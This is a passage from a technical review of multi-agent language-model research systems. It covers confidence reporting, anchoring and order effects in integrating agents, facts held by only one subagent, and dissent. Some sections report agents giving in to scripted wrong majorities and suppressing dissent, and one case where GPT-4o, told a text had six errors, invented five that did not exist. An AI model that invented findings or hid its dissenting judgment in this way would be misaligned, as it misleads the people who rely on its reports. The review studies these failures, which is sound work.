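Shi and colleagues tested how much of an agent's doubt survives in different forms. They used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered HotpotQA questions with the help of a web search. For each question they drew 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. If nearly all 20 meant the same thing, they counted the model as certain, and if the answers were scattered, as uncertain. The exact measure was semantic entropy,

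H = −∑ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

A separate predictor then received one answer, with or without a signal of the model's uncertainty, and had to predict whether the model had been uncertain.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numeric score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
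| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes internally on the way to its output, did best here. But the large improvement from using words instead of a score may matter more to most developers, because any model can write words.

The experiment tested whether a predictor could recover the model's uncertainty, but did not test whether an integrator would give better answers with it. A model that makes the same mistake 20 times also counts as certain. Shi and colleagues chose a small model because a stronger one might have been certain about most questions.

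The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. In a breakdown of 600 questions, the model was uncertain about 79%. If the comparison used the same cut-off, a predictor that always guessed "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the one that received a description in words. AUROC doesn't reward such guessing, so it is the better measure here.

Confidence figures are short and easy to compare, but their meaning depends on where they come from. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities for its next tokens do not directly measure whether its claim is true. The paper also separates the uncertainty of a single step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. If an agent is 80% sure that a document is genuine, and 90% sure that it has drawn the right conclusion if the document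 is genuine, the chance that both hold is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A report that gives only the 90% leaves out the inherited uncertainty about whether the document is genuine.

A single confidence number also mixes kinds of doubt that need different remedies. E may be unsure because the evidence is thin, in which case more searching could help, or because the instruction didn't say which illness to look into, in which case the integrator should rewrite it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), agents gave one number for confidence in their next action and another for how incomplete the request was. Half the tasks lacked necessary details. On simulated household tasks, agents that gave both numbers scored 73% higher at asking for clarification at the right times than agents that gave a single confidence number, averaged over five models.

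Words can convey the reason for a doubt as well as its strength. An integrator can learn what to check from "The health worker may have meant last year's outbreak", but not from "40%". But readers differ over what "possible" or "likely" means, which is why intelligence services have official scales for such terms. A hedge is also easy to drop when summarizing a report.

Reporting alternative explanations helps most when new evidence arrives. Suppose E assigns 30% to the leak, 50% to a virus and 20% to contaminated food, and a laboratory then rules out the virus. The integrator can divide each remaining probability by their sum, which raises the leak to 0.3/0.5 = 60% and food to 40%. If E had reported only "leak, 30%", the integrator couldn't make this correction because it wouldn't know that most of the other 70% was assigned to the virus.

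*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built on this principle. The method passes on candidate answers, each with its degree of support and part of the model's internal representation of it. A trained component adjusts the support as evidence comes in. The method gave better answers than four rival methods in all eight combinations of two models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and four question sets. On yes-or-no questions with the Qwen model, it scored 0.831, against 0.787 for the best rival. A written list of alternatives would need no access to the model's internals, but it makes reports longer.

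**Internal states** keep the most information but are the least practical. The sending and receiving models have to be compatible, and people can't read them. Most commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide their internals, as Matsnev notes, so developers who build on them can use only the text the models write.

### Training agents to report calibrated confidence

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried to make the number itself trustworthy. In their system, MASCAL, a subagent answers its question, writes an assessment of how reliable the answer is, and then produces a probability that the answer is correct. The system computes this probability from the model's internal scores for two marker tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. If the scores are z_H and z_L, the confidence is

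c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_H − z_L)),

so a lead of 2 for the high marker gives about 88%.

During training, the subagent earns a reward for correct answers and a separate one for accurate confidence, equal to 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.19, and a wrong answer given with 30% earns 0.91. If the subagent is right with probability q, its expected loss is

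q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²,

which is smallest when c = q. Honest confidence therefore pays best. A further training signal adjusts the probability directly towards the record of right and wrong answers.

The agent that reads the reports needs training too. Fan and colleagues first trained the subagents, then froze them and trained the reader on the reports they produced, including wrong ones. They gave extra weight to the points in the reader's output that changed most when they hid the subagents' confidence.

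In report fusion, the set-up closest to an integrator, two subagents answer the same part of a question, and a third agent reads both reports, searches further if necessary and gives the final answer. All the agents started from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy averaged 61.5% over three sets of questions, compared with 54.8% for the same arrangement trained without confidence and 50.5% for a trained single agent. The gain over training without confidence was about 13 points on one set and 3 to 4 on the other two.

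Hiding the subagents' confidence from the reader in the trained system tested whether those numbers made the difference. Accuracy fell to 55.0%, almost exactly the level of the system trained without confidence. The reader also searched more when the reported confidence was low, as a sensible integrator would.

Misleading confidence values can be worse than none, depending on the task. When one agent reviewed another's solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy was 78.7% with the real confidence values, 77.4% with none and 73.1% with random ones. In report fusion, random values did no more harm than missing ones. Fan and colleagues also cite a version without the direct calibration signal, which scored only 51.8% in report fusion. However, they removed that signal from the reader's training, not the subagents', so the random values are a better test of how bad confidence values affect a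 reader.

The most discouraging result for developers who use commercial models is probably that when agents wrote their confidence as text, the system reached 56.3% in report fusion even after training, only 1.5 points above the system without confidence. Most of the benefit came from taking the probability from the model's internal scores.

Knowing which answers are doubtful also helps less than expected from the earlier arithmetic, because a second attempt often fails too. Reworking the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy in report fusion by 0.66 points, compared with 0.09 for a random 20%. Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold, since the most confident fifth of answers were 86% to 97% correct across the four set-ups.

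The training also requires questions with known answers. Fan and colleagues showed that the calibration carries over to other question sets of the same kind and to longer chains of agents. But a subagent like E, trained on questions with short, checkable answers, would have to judge how confident to be about the cause of an outbreak, which may not be known for years.

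## Anchoring of the integrating agent

Even if every subagent reports its doubts accurately, the integrator may give too much weight to whatever it read or assumed first. Anchoring occurs when an early or prominent value or hypothesis pulls a later judgment toward it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw an arbitrary number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

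An arbitrary number should not affect the integrator's answer, but a subagent's report usually contains evidence, so an integrator that becomes more confident after reading it may be reasoning correctly. To tell anchoring from justified updating, a developer can give the integrator the same reports in a different order and check whether its answer changes. It shouldn't, because a hypothesis has the same probability given reports r₁ and r₂ as it does given r₂ and r₁.

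A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a developer using the order-swap test also has to run each order several times and measure how much the answer varies when the order stays the same. The order must also carry no information. If the integrator has evidence that the most reliable report comes first, it's right to favour that report.

### The factory leak in two orders

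As before, suppose the odds start even and A's press release multiplies them by 3. D's water tests divide them by 3. The integrator rightly ignores B and C, which add nothing to A, and leaves E's weak hint aside. The final odds are 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1, a probability of 50%, whichever report comes first.

Now let the integrator give the later report only half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of its factor:

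- With A first, the odds are 3 × 1/√3 ≈ 1.73, or 63%.
- With D first, the odds are 1/3 × √3 ≈ 0.58, or 37%.

Neither answer would look careless. An integrator that read A's report first might object that D's samples could have come from the wrong wells, while one that read D's first might object that a press release is a weak source. Both objections are fair, and an integrator without an anchor would raise both.

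Anchoring can also influence what the integrator investigates next. It might send a new subagent to find out how the chemical reached the residents if it reads A first, or whether a virus was going round if it reads D first. The two investigations would collect different evidence, and reordering the original five reports wouldn't undo that.

An integrator can anchor on at least three things: the hypothesis in its own plan, the first or most prominent report, and its own draft. A report's prominence depends on its source's reputation as well as its position. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a model with a prestigious name acted as an anchor when its verdict came first, but a less prestigious model in the same position did not.

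Swapping the order of the reports can't reveal an anchor in the plan, because the plan is the same in both orders. A developer would have to keep the reports the same and change the hypothesis. To detect an anchor in the draft, the developer would compare a revised draft with an answer written from scratch.

### Order effects during a search

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A program generated small fictional worlds, so the agents couldn't answer from memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 short documents in that world, three named Ines Ashdown (the right answer), two named Maren Morrow, and the rest were irrelevant.

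An agent had three actions in total, which it could use to search for documents or open them. Its first search returned one document for the right candidate, one for the wrong candidate and one irrelevant document. The two versions of the experiment differed only in which candidate came first.

In nine of the ten models, agents gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong candidate came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, and was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, gave so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is unclear.

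The error arose at different stages in different models. When the wrong candidate came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 trials but did so in 43% of the others, so its main problem was failing to open such documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened one in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

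These effects may be so large because the agents often faced a tie. Three actions are enough for one search and two documents, so an agent could easily see one document for each candidate and never learn that the full collection favoured the right one by three to two. Little besides order could then influence its choice. The agent could also decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89% of trials. The size of the effect depended on details of the set-up. For Opus 5, it was 7 points in one earlier version and 36 in another.

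When Xiao and Yu supplied all five relevant documents in full, with no searching, nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order on wrong answers. Qwen3-Next showed one of 7.5 points. This is encouraging, but counting wrong answers can miss a shift from right answers to refusals. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 141 of 200 cases with the right candidate first and in 125 with the wrong one first, and declined to choose in most of the rest. (The other documents were also in a different order, so the first position may not explain the whole difference.)

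An integrator that reads five finished reports and then writes an answer is much like the models that received everything at once. If it instead reads two reports and then chooses what to investigate next, it is more like the searching agents, and the order of the reports probably affects it more.

### Hypotheses and dead ends

Xiao and Yu also tested what happens when the user offers a wrong guess and asks the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six models but did not detectably fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna included the guessed name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user offered no guess. Most of its searches then returned more documents for the guess than against it.

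When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller, and the only detectable one was a gain of 9.5 points for GLM-5. This is mildly reassuring about the integrator's plan. But a subagent receives the integrator's hypothesis as part of its instructions, where it resembles a user's guess, so the hypothesis could mislead the subagent even if it has little effect on the integrator.

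The closest evidence on drafts comes from agents that started with a record of ten earlier search steps. Eight models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search when those steps had led to a dead end than when they were irrelevant. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and 4 to 17 points for the other seven. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

Describing the earlier work in the prompt as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. If the same is true of drafts, giving a draft to a fresh agent won't remove the anchor. The fresh agent would have to start from the reports without seeing the draft.

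### Numbers as anchors

Several experiments use numbers as anchors because a shift in a number is easy to measure. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the United Nations experiment for six small models: Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version), Gemma, Phi-2, Falcon-RW, GPT-Neo and GPT-2. These models were released between 2019 and early 2024 and are far too weak to act as integrators today. He computed the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then used these probabilities to calculate its average answer. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised this average by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment with people, though the questions differed.

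In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested twelve larger models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. They report anchoring rates from 38% for Mistral-Large to 51% for Llama-3-70B. The models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they were already about two years old or more when the paper appeared.

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked newer models to find the errors in a text and gave them an error count that was either two too high or two too low. The number of errors reported by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 82% and 88%, respectively, of the difference between the two stated counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number barely changed.

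Yang notes that the models may have been following instructions, since the prompt stated the number as a fact. Either way, an integrator that tells a subagent to find the three causes of an outbreak may well get three causes, whether or not there are three. In one of Yang's cases, GPT-4o had found a single real error, and when told there were six, it added five that didn't exist.

More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce anchoring much. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave reasoning models from four families different thinking budgets and found no reliable decline in bias as they used more tokens. Confidence may matter more. According to earlier work cited in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models are more resistant to anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, than when they are unsure. That would fit the large effects Xiao and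 Yu found in near-ties.

### Whether anchoring is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also claim to prove that anchoring and an advantage for early information are unavoidable in models that process text in sequence. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Early tokens can therefore influence everything after them. Wu and colleagues measure this advantage by adding up the attention a position receives. For one layer and n tokens, it is

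Φ(j) = Aⱼⱼ + Aⱼ₊₁,ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j.

They argue that Φ is always larger for earlier positions. This is true if tokens spread their attention evenly, but it doesn't follow from their assumptions. In a sequence of three tokens, the first can attend only to itself. If the second also attends only to itself, and the third only to the second, then Φ(1) = 1 and Φ(2) = 2, so Φ is larger for the later position. Real models don't give exactly zero attention to a token they can attend to, but they can come close enough for the same result.

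The theorem about early information also assumes most of its conclusion. One of its assumptions is that a model's output depends on position as well as content, and its conclusion is that reordering some input changes the probability of some output. Any competent model has this property, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. The proof doesn't show that the change favours early information, that it is large enough to matter, or that reordering whole reports causes it.

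The anchoring theorem is meant to show that an irrelevant anchor always leaves some information in the answer. Wu and colleagues estimate at least 3.2 nats (units of information) for a typical model. That estimate can't be right for their own experiment, which used one high and one low anchor per question, because a choice between two values can carry at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Researchers have also designed models in which order has no effect. *Set-LLM* (2025) drops the causal mask, so it falls outside the theorems' assumptions. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) and *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead change which parts of the input can attend to each other. The 2026 method keeps causal masking within each unit of input, blocks attention between units, and gives them all the same starting position. If each report were a unit,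 the model would have no way to tell which one came first.

*RoToR* (2025) points out that methods of this kind prevent one segment from attending to another. The model couldn't interpret D's water tests in light of A's press release until it reached the text after both reports. Developers also need access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't offer. Order effects may therefore be hard to avoid in practice with commercial models, though their size varies a great deal between models.

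### When order has little effect

The clearest contrary result comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments on two topics, and a trained evaluator scored how well the summary represented each comment. The scores did not consistently rise or fall from the start of the list of comments to the end. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) similarly found little position bias in most models when agents chose from randomly ordered lists of songs, and more in people.

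Part of the explanation may be that summarising comments doesn't require a choice between rivals. It can't be the whole explanation, because Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, found an order effect in summaries too. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, in all six orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was medium-sized for the neutral articles and those in favour, and smaller for those against. Two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant difference.

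Repetition seems a more likely reason. Among 1,000 comments, a view near the top probably recurs further down, so a summary that draws mainly on the early comments will still represent many of the later ones. If so, a fact's position matters more when only one report contains it.

The measurement may also have missed a small effect. The evaluator's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments (about 0.48), and the analysis compared different comments at different positions instead of moving the same comment, as an order-swap test does. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

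Order can matter far more when agents read one another's conclusions in turn. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), four agents with different roles assessed 5,760 applications. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% depending only on the order of the agents.

### Remedies

Shuffling the reports is easy and prevents the same subagent from always going first, so no subagent gets a systematic advantage over many questions. Each answer still depends on the order in which the integrating agent reads the reports.

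To improve a single answer, the integrator can write several syntheses, each from a different order of the reports, and compare them. If the answer is a probability, averaging over every possible order removes the order effect, but this takes 120 syntheses for five reports and 3.6 million for ten. Wu and colleagues show that averaging over a random sample of k orders leaves a typical error of at most 0.5/√k, which is 10 percentage points for 25 orders.

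In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reversing the order of candidate solutions changes a model's choice. Four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters chose between rival solutions to mathematics problems, then chose again with the solutions in reverse order. The reversal changed 48.3% of wrong choices and 14.0% of right ones, compared with 44.2% and 11.7% when the models were asked again in the same order. Reversing the order therefore appears to add little to simply asking again as a way to detect wrong choices.

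On problems where the models' choices conflicted, accuracy was 37.6% without a second round, 39.2% with simple repetition and 39.3% with reversal, so nearly all the benefit came from asking twice rather than from changing the order. Choices that stayed the same after the reversal were right more often than first choices overall (42.4% versus 30.3%), but most were still wrong, so passing the order-swap test does not show that an integrator's choice is correct.

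Long written answers are harder to combine than probabilities or votes, and an agent that merges ten syntheses also has to read them in some order, so it may be anchored too. It may be more useful to treat disagreement between the syntheses as a warning than to merge them. If the leak is the cause in the synthesis with A first but is ruled out in the one with D first, the integrator should present the question as open or look for more evidence.

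The integrator could also write its criteria for weighing evidence before reading any reports. For example, it might decide that measurements outweigh statements from interested parties before it knows which side has the measurements. None of these studies tested this, although psychologists have tested whether a related procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, reduces order effects in people.

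The closest tests with language models concern instructions in the prompt. Xiao and Yu told agents that had received a wrong guess to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 to 40 points in four models but fell by 10.5 points in MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence. Accuracy hardly changed in Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong guess hadn't harmed. Kraishan had models restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions, but that is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

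## Facts that only one subagent holds

A subagent can hold a minority finding, a fact that few or no others have found, whose importance isn't clear from that subagent's research alone. Suppose subagent B reads in a newspaper that the chemical escaped on a Tuesday, and subagent E finds a health worker who says the first patient fell ill the day before. Neither date is remarkable by itself, but together they show that the leak can't have caused the first case and probably didn't cause the outbreak.

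B says yes and E is unsure, so neither of them dissents. An integrator that looks for disagreement would turn to D's water tests and might never ask about dates. (Agents can also suppress contrary judgments, which is a different problem.)

### Groups that know enough and still choose wrongly

Psychologists study this with a puzzle called a hidden profile. The members of a group have enough facts between them to pick the best option, but the facts each member starts with favour a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which a group of three has seven equally convincing arguments for option A and four for option B. All three members know the four arguments for B. They share only one argument for A, and each knows two more that the others don't. Each member therefore sees four arguments for B and three for A, and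 prefers B.

In one experiment, students in groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A's full profile had eight positive and four negative points, and the other two had four of each. In one condition, every student read the full profiles. In another, each student read only two of A's positive points and all four negative ones, but all four of B's positive points and only one negative. These groups could have pieced together the full profiles by talking, but they tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start.

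Stasser and Titus had predicted this for two reasons. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. For example, if each person who knows a fact independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everyone already knew. Money doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle,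 Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate and gave every characteristic an explicit rating, but the groups still did worse than guessing.

An integrator reads alone, so experiments on individuals are more relevant to it than experiments on groups. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some of the facts, then had each person read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. People whose first facts had pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, found the same effect without the discussion format, and estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact. They attribute the effect to people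 testing a fact harder when it contradicts their view, and so finding more wrong with it. An integrator that forms a view from its own plan or from the first two reports could anchor on that view in the same way.

### The same puzzle with language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The facts about the truck and the fire rule out East Town only when combined. The right answer is the remaining option, North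 Hill, which looks poor on the facts all four agents share.

Three of the tasks are handmade and five come from experiments with people. For the rest, GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 that passed two tests. GPT-4.1 agents had to choose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. The reasoning is therefore easy for an agent that has all the facts and is at least as capable as GPT-4.1.

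Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After a discussion, agents that each held only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone did not always do well in a group. People have the same difficulty but may have it to a lesser degree. On the three handmade tasks, they chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 agents.

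These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 30.1% is a poor guide to how often current ones fail. The set-up probably also made sharing harder than necessary. The prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task has eight facts and doesn't know which ones the others lack, so it has little basis for choosing which to mention.

Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. GPT-4.1 agents gained 35 points from discussion in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five, which makes the trend less certain.

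### Sharing facts and combining them

To find out which step fails, Li and colleagues attached all of an agent's facts to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy less, to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini, because a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

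The starting figures are oddly low, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55% on the whole benchmark. The improvement would probably be smaller on all 65 tasks, though 98.2% is still far above 55%.

Another benchmark, *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It splits the input of 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. The simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one agent to collect a result from each of the others. The hardest, such as sorting a list, may need data to pass between any two agents. Over 1,620 experiments with three open-weight models, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next.

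The agents organised their communication sensibly without being told how. When finding the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all messages to a single agent. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness on the simplest tasks but only 62% for success.

Their own classification of failures supports this only in part. The most common failure, in 37.2% of the classified runs, was submitting an answer too early. One agent had contacted 28 of 100 agents when it submitted 208 instead of 114. That agent was missing information, so its error says little about how well it combines facts. In 28.6% of runs, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer, which is a genuine failure to combine. In 29.9% the agents ended up with different answers, which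 matters less in a research system, where only the integrator has to answer. (A run could have more than one kind of failure.)

On the hardest tasks, groups did worse when one agent made itself the leader and collected everything. Liu and colleagues think the volume of data overwhelmed it. An integrator has this role by design, but it normally receives condensed reports rather than raw data.

In their tests of a single agent with the whole input, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on the simplest tasks 96.7% of the time when the input was sized for two agents, and 20% of the time when it was sized for a hundred. The two benchmarks are therefore compatible, because a model can combine the eleven short facts of the evacuation task almost perfectly and still fail with thousands of numbers. The volume of reports an integrator receives is probably somewhere in between, so passing on every fact would help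 up to a point.

### Facts that disappear in rewriting

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts survive a discussion. Their framework, DelibTrace, breaks a text into short factual statements and labels a fact critical if leaving it out could change a yes-or-no judgment. They applied it to 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned opinion, wrote a post, and then rewrote it three times after reading other agents' posts. GPT-5 checked which facts each post contained.

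The measure of survival is the Jaccard index,

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

where X is the set of facts at the start and Y the set in the latest posts. For the whole team, X contains every fact, so the index is just the share of facts that at least one post still mentions. For a single agent it can mislead. An agent that keeps its five facts and adds five from other agents scores 5/10, although it has lost nothing.

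The first posts together contained nearly all the facts. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every post, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read each other. GPT-4.1 lost the most, perhaps because it writes more briefly. Its short descriptions of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones, so details such as the day of a leak are more likely to be lost.

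Wan and colleagues also tested agents that rewrote their posts three times without reading anyone else's. GPT-4.1 then lost 19.2 percentage points of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8 in a full discussion. So more than two thirds of the loss in the full discussion came from agents responding to each other. The rest came from rewriting alone, which removed about 7% of the remaining facts each time if the rate is constant. A large research system that summarises its reports again before the integrator reads them risks a similar loss at each stage.

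A fact missing from the last post is still in the first one, so readers can recover it if the system keeps the original reports available.

### Drawing out unmentioned facts

A better-organised discussion can recover many of the hidden facts. In one procedure, Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts per round and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the evidence and voted. Three models achieved 73% to 80% accuracy on the same 18 tasks.

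*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to decide what should happen after each message. The agents state a probability for each option, and the controller uses these and the transcript to work out how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then requests one of four things: a challenge to the leading option, an explanation of a disagreement, a new fact, or a contribution from a quiet agent. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, since it's the most likely to have facts it hasn't shared.

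The system also tries out each possible request before committing to one. If the controller's choice falls too far short of the best request, the system uses the best one instead. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee on this shortfall, but the guarantee applies to a score for the state of the discussion and doesn't ensure a correct answer.

With a controller that follows fixed rules, accuracy on HiddenBench tasks averaged 83% over 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. It was also 13 points higher than when agents had all the facts but didn't discuss them. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the scores they are compared with are multiples of 1/195, so the two probably come from different sets of runs and may not be directly comparable. The controlled discussions also used far more computation than a single answer. Still, the choice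 of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the option of calling on quiet agents.

### When subagents can't talk to each other

The failure rates from these experiments don't apply directly to research systems, because most of the experiments let the agents talk to each other, whereas research subagents usually work alone and report to one integrator. Isolated subagents can't settle on a shared view too early, and they don't drop facts in response to other agents' posts. A subagent's report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens also has room for far more than two sentences. Adding subagents doesn't reduce the space each one has, but it gives the integrator more to read.

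The advantage of widely known facts does carry over, because it doesn't depend on discussion. The integrator has four chances to learn a fact that four subagents found, but only one if a single subagent found it. It may also give the repeated fact too much weight. People fail to correct for repetition in hidden profiles, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

Even careful reporting can fail when the answer depends on several facts, each held by only one subagent. If four subagents each hold one necessary fact and independently report it 90% of the time, all four facts reach the integrator only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

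The experiment in which agents disclosed all their facts at once is the closest to a system whose integrator receives complete reports, and its results are encouraging. But each agent had only a handful of facts and could pass on all of them, whereas a subagent in a research system has to leave out nearly all of what it read.

### Why a subagent leaves out the decisive fact

Isolation makes it harder for a subagent to recognise which facts are relevant, because a fact may matter only in combination with another subagent's report. In a discussion, the agent that has the fact about the fire may learn about the truck and connect the two. An isolated subagent never learns about the truck, so it has to judge each fact using only its own information.

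In the factory leak, let H be "the leak caused the illness", t the day of the leak, m the day the first patient fell ill, and K everything else that B has read. For B, the day of the leak changes nothing:

P(H | t, K) = P(H | K).

With both dates, however, P(H | t, m, K) is close to zero. B correctly judges the date uninformative given the information it has, so telling B to include everything relevant won't reliably help. A more capable model in B's place would have the same difficulty unless it guessed what the other subagents might find.

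The integrator can reduce the problem by asking every subagent for dates, places and quantities. B will then report the day of the leak even if it seems unimportant. This works only for the kinds of detail the integrator thought to ask for. Longer reports, or a list of claims attached to each one, would preserve more, but they would also use up the context that splitting the work was meant to save.

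The integrator can also question subagents after they finish. If each date has a 30% chance of getting into a report, both get in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. With questioning, one date may be enough, because an integrator that reads that the first patient fell ill on a Monday can ask the other subagents when the leak happened. At least one date gets in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. This is an upper limit on how often the integrator gets both dates, since it has to see why the first one matters and the subagent it asks has to find the other in its transcript. In the remaining 49% of cases, neither date reaches the integrator, so it has no reason to ask.

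## Dissenting judgments and how they disappear

In the factory leak, D openly contradicts A, B and C by concluding that the leak did not cause the illness. Its dissent can still disappear in three ways:

- D withholds it. D learns that A, B and C all blame the leak, and reports "yes" as well.
- The integrator drops it. D reports "no", but the answer says only that the leak caused the illness.
- The integrator outvotes it. The answer mentions D's conclusion, then sides with A, B and C because there are three of them, and nobody looks at the water tests.

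A developer can tell whether a dissent was withheld, dropped or outvoted by comparing the dissenting agent's report with the final answer. A withheld dissent is missing from both, and a dropped one is only in the report. An outvoted one is in both, but the final answer gives a head count as the only reason for rejecting it. Improving the integrator helps with dropped and outvoted dissents but can't recover one that the agent never reported.

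### Agents that give in to a majority

Withheld dissent is hard to study because an agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for the difference inside the model. They used questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", which a model answers through an unstated intermediate fact (Spain). An agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

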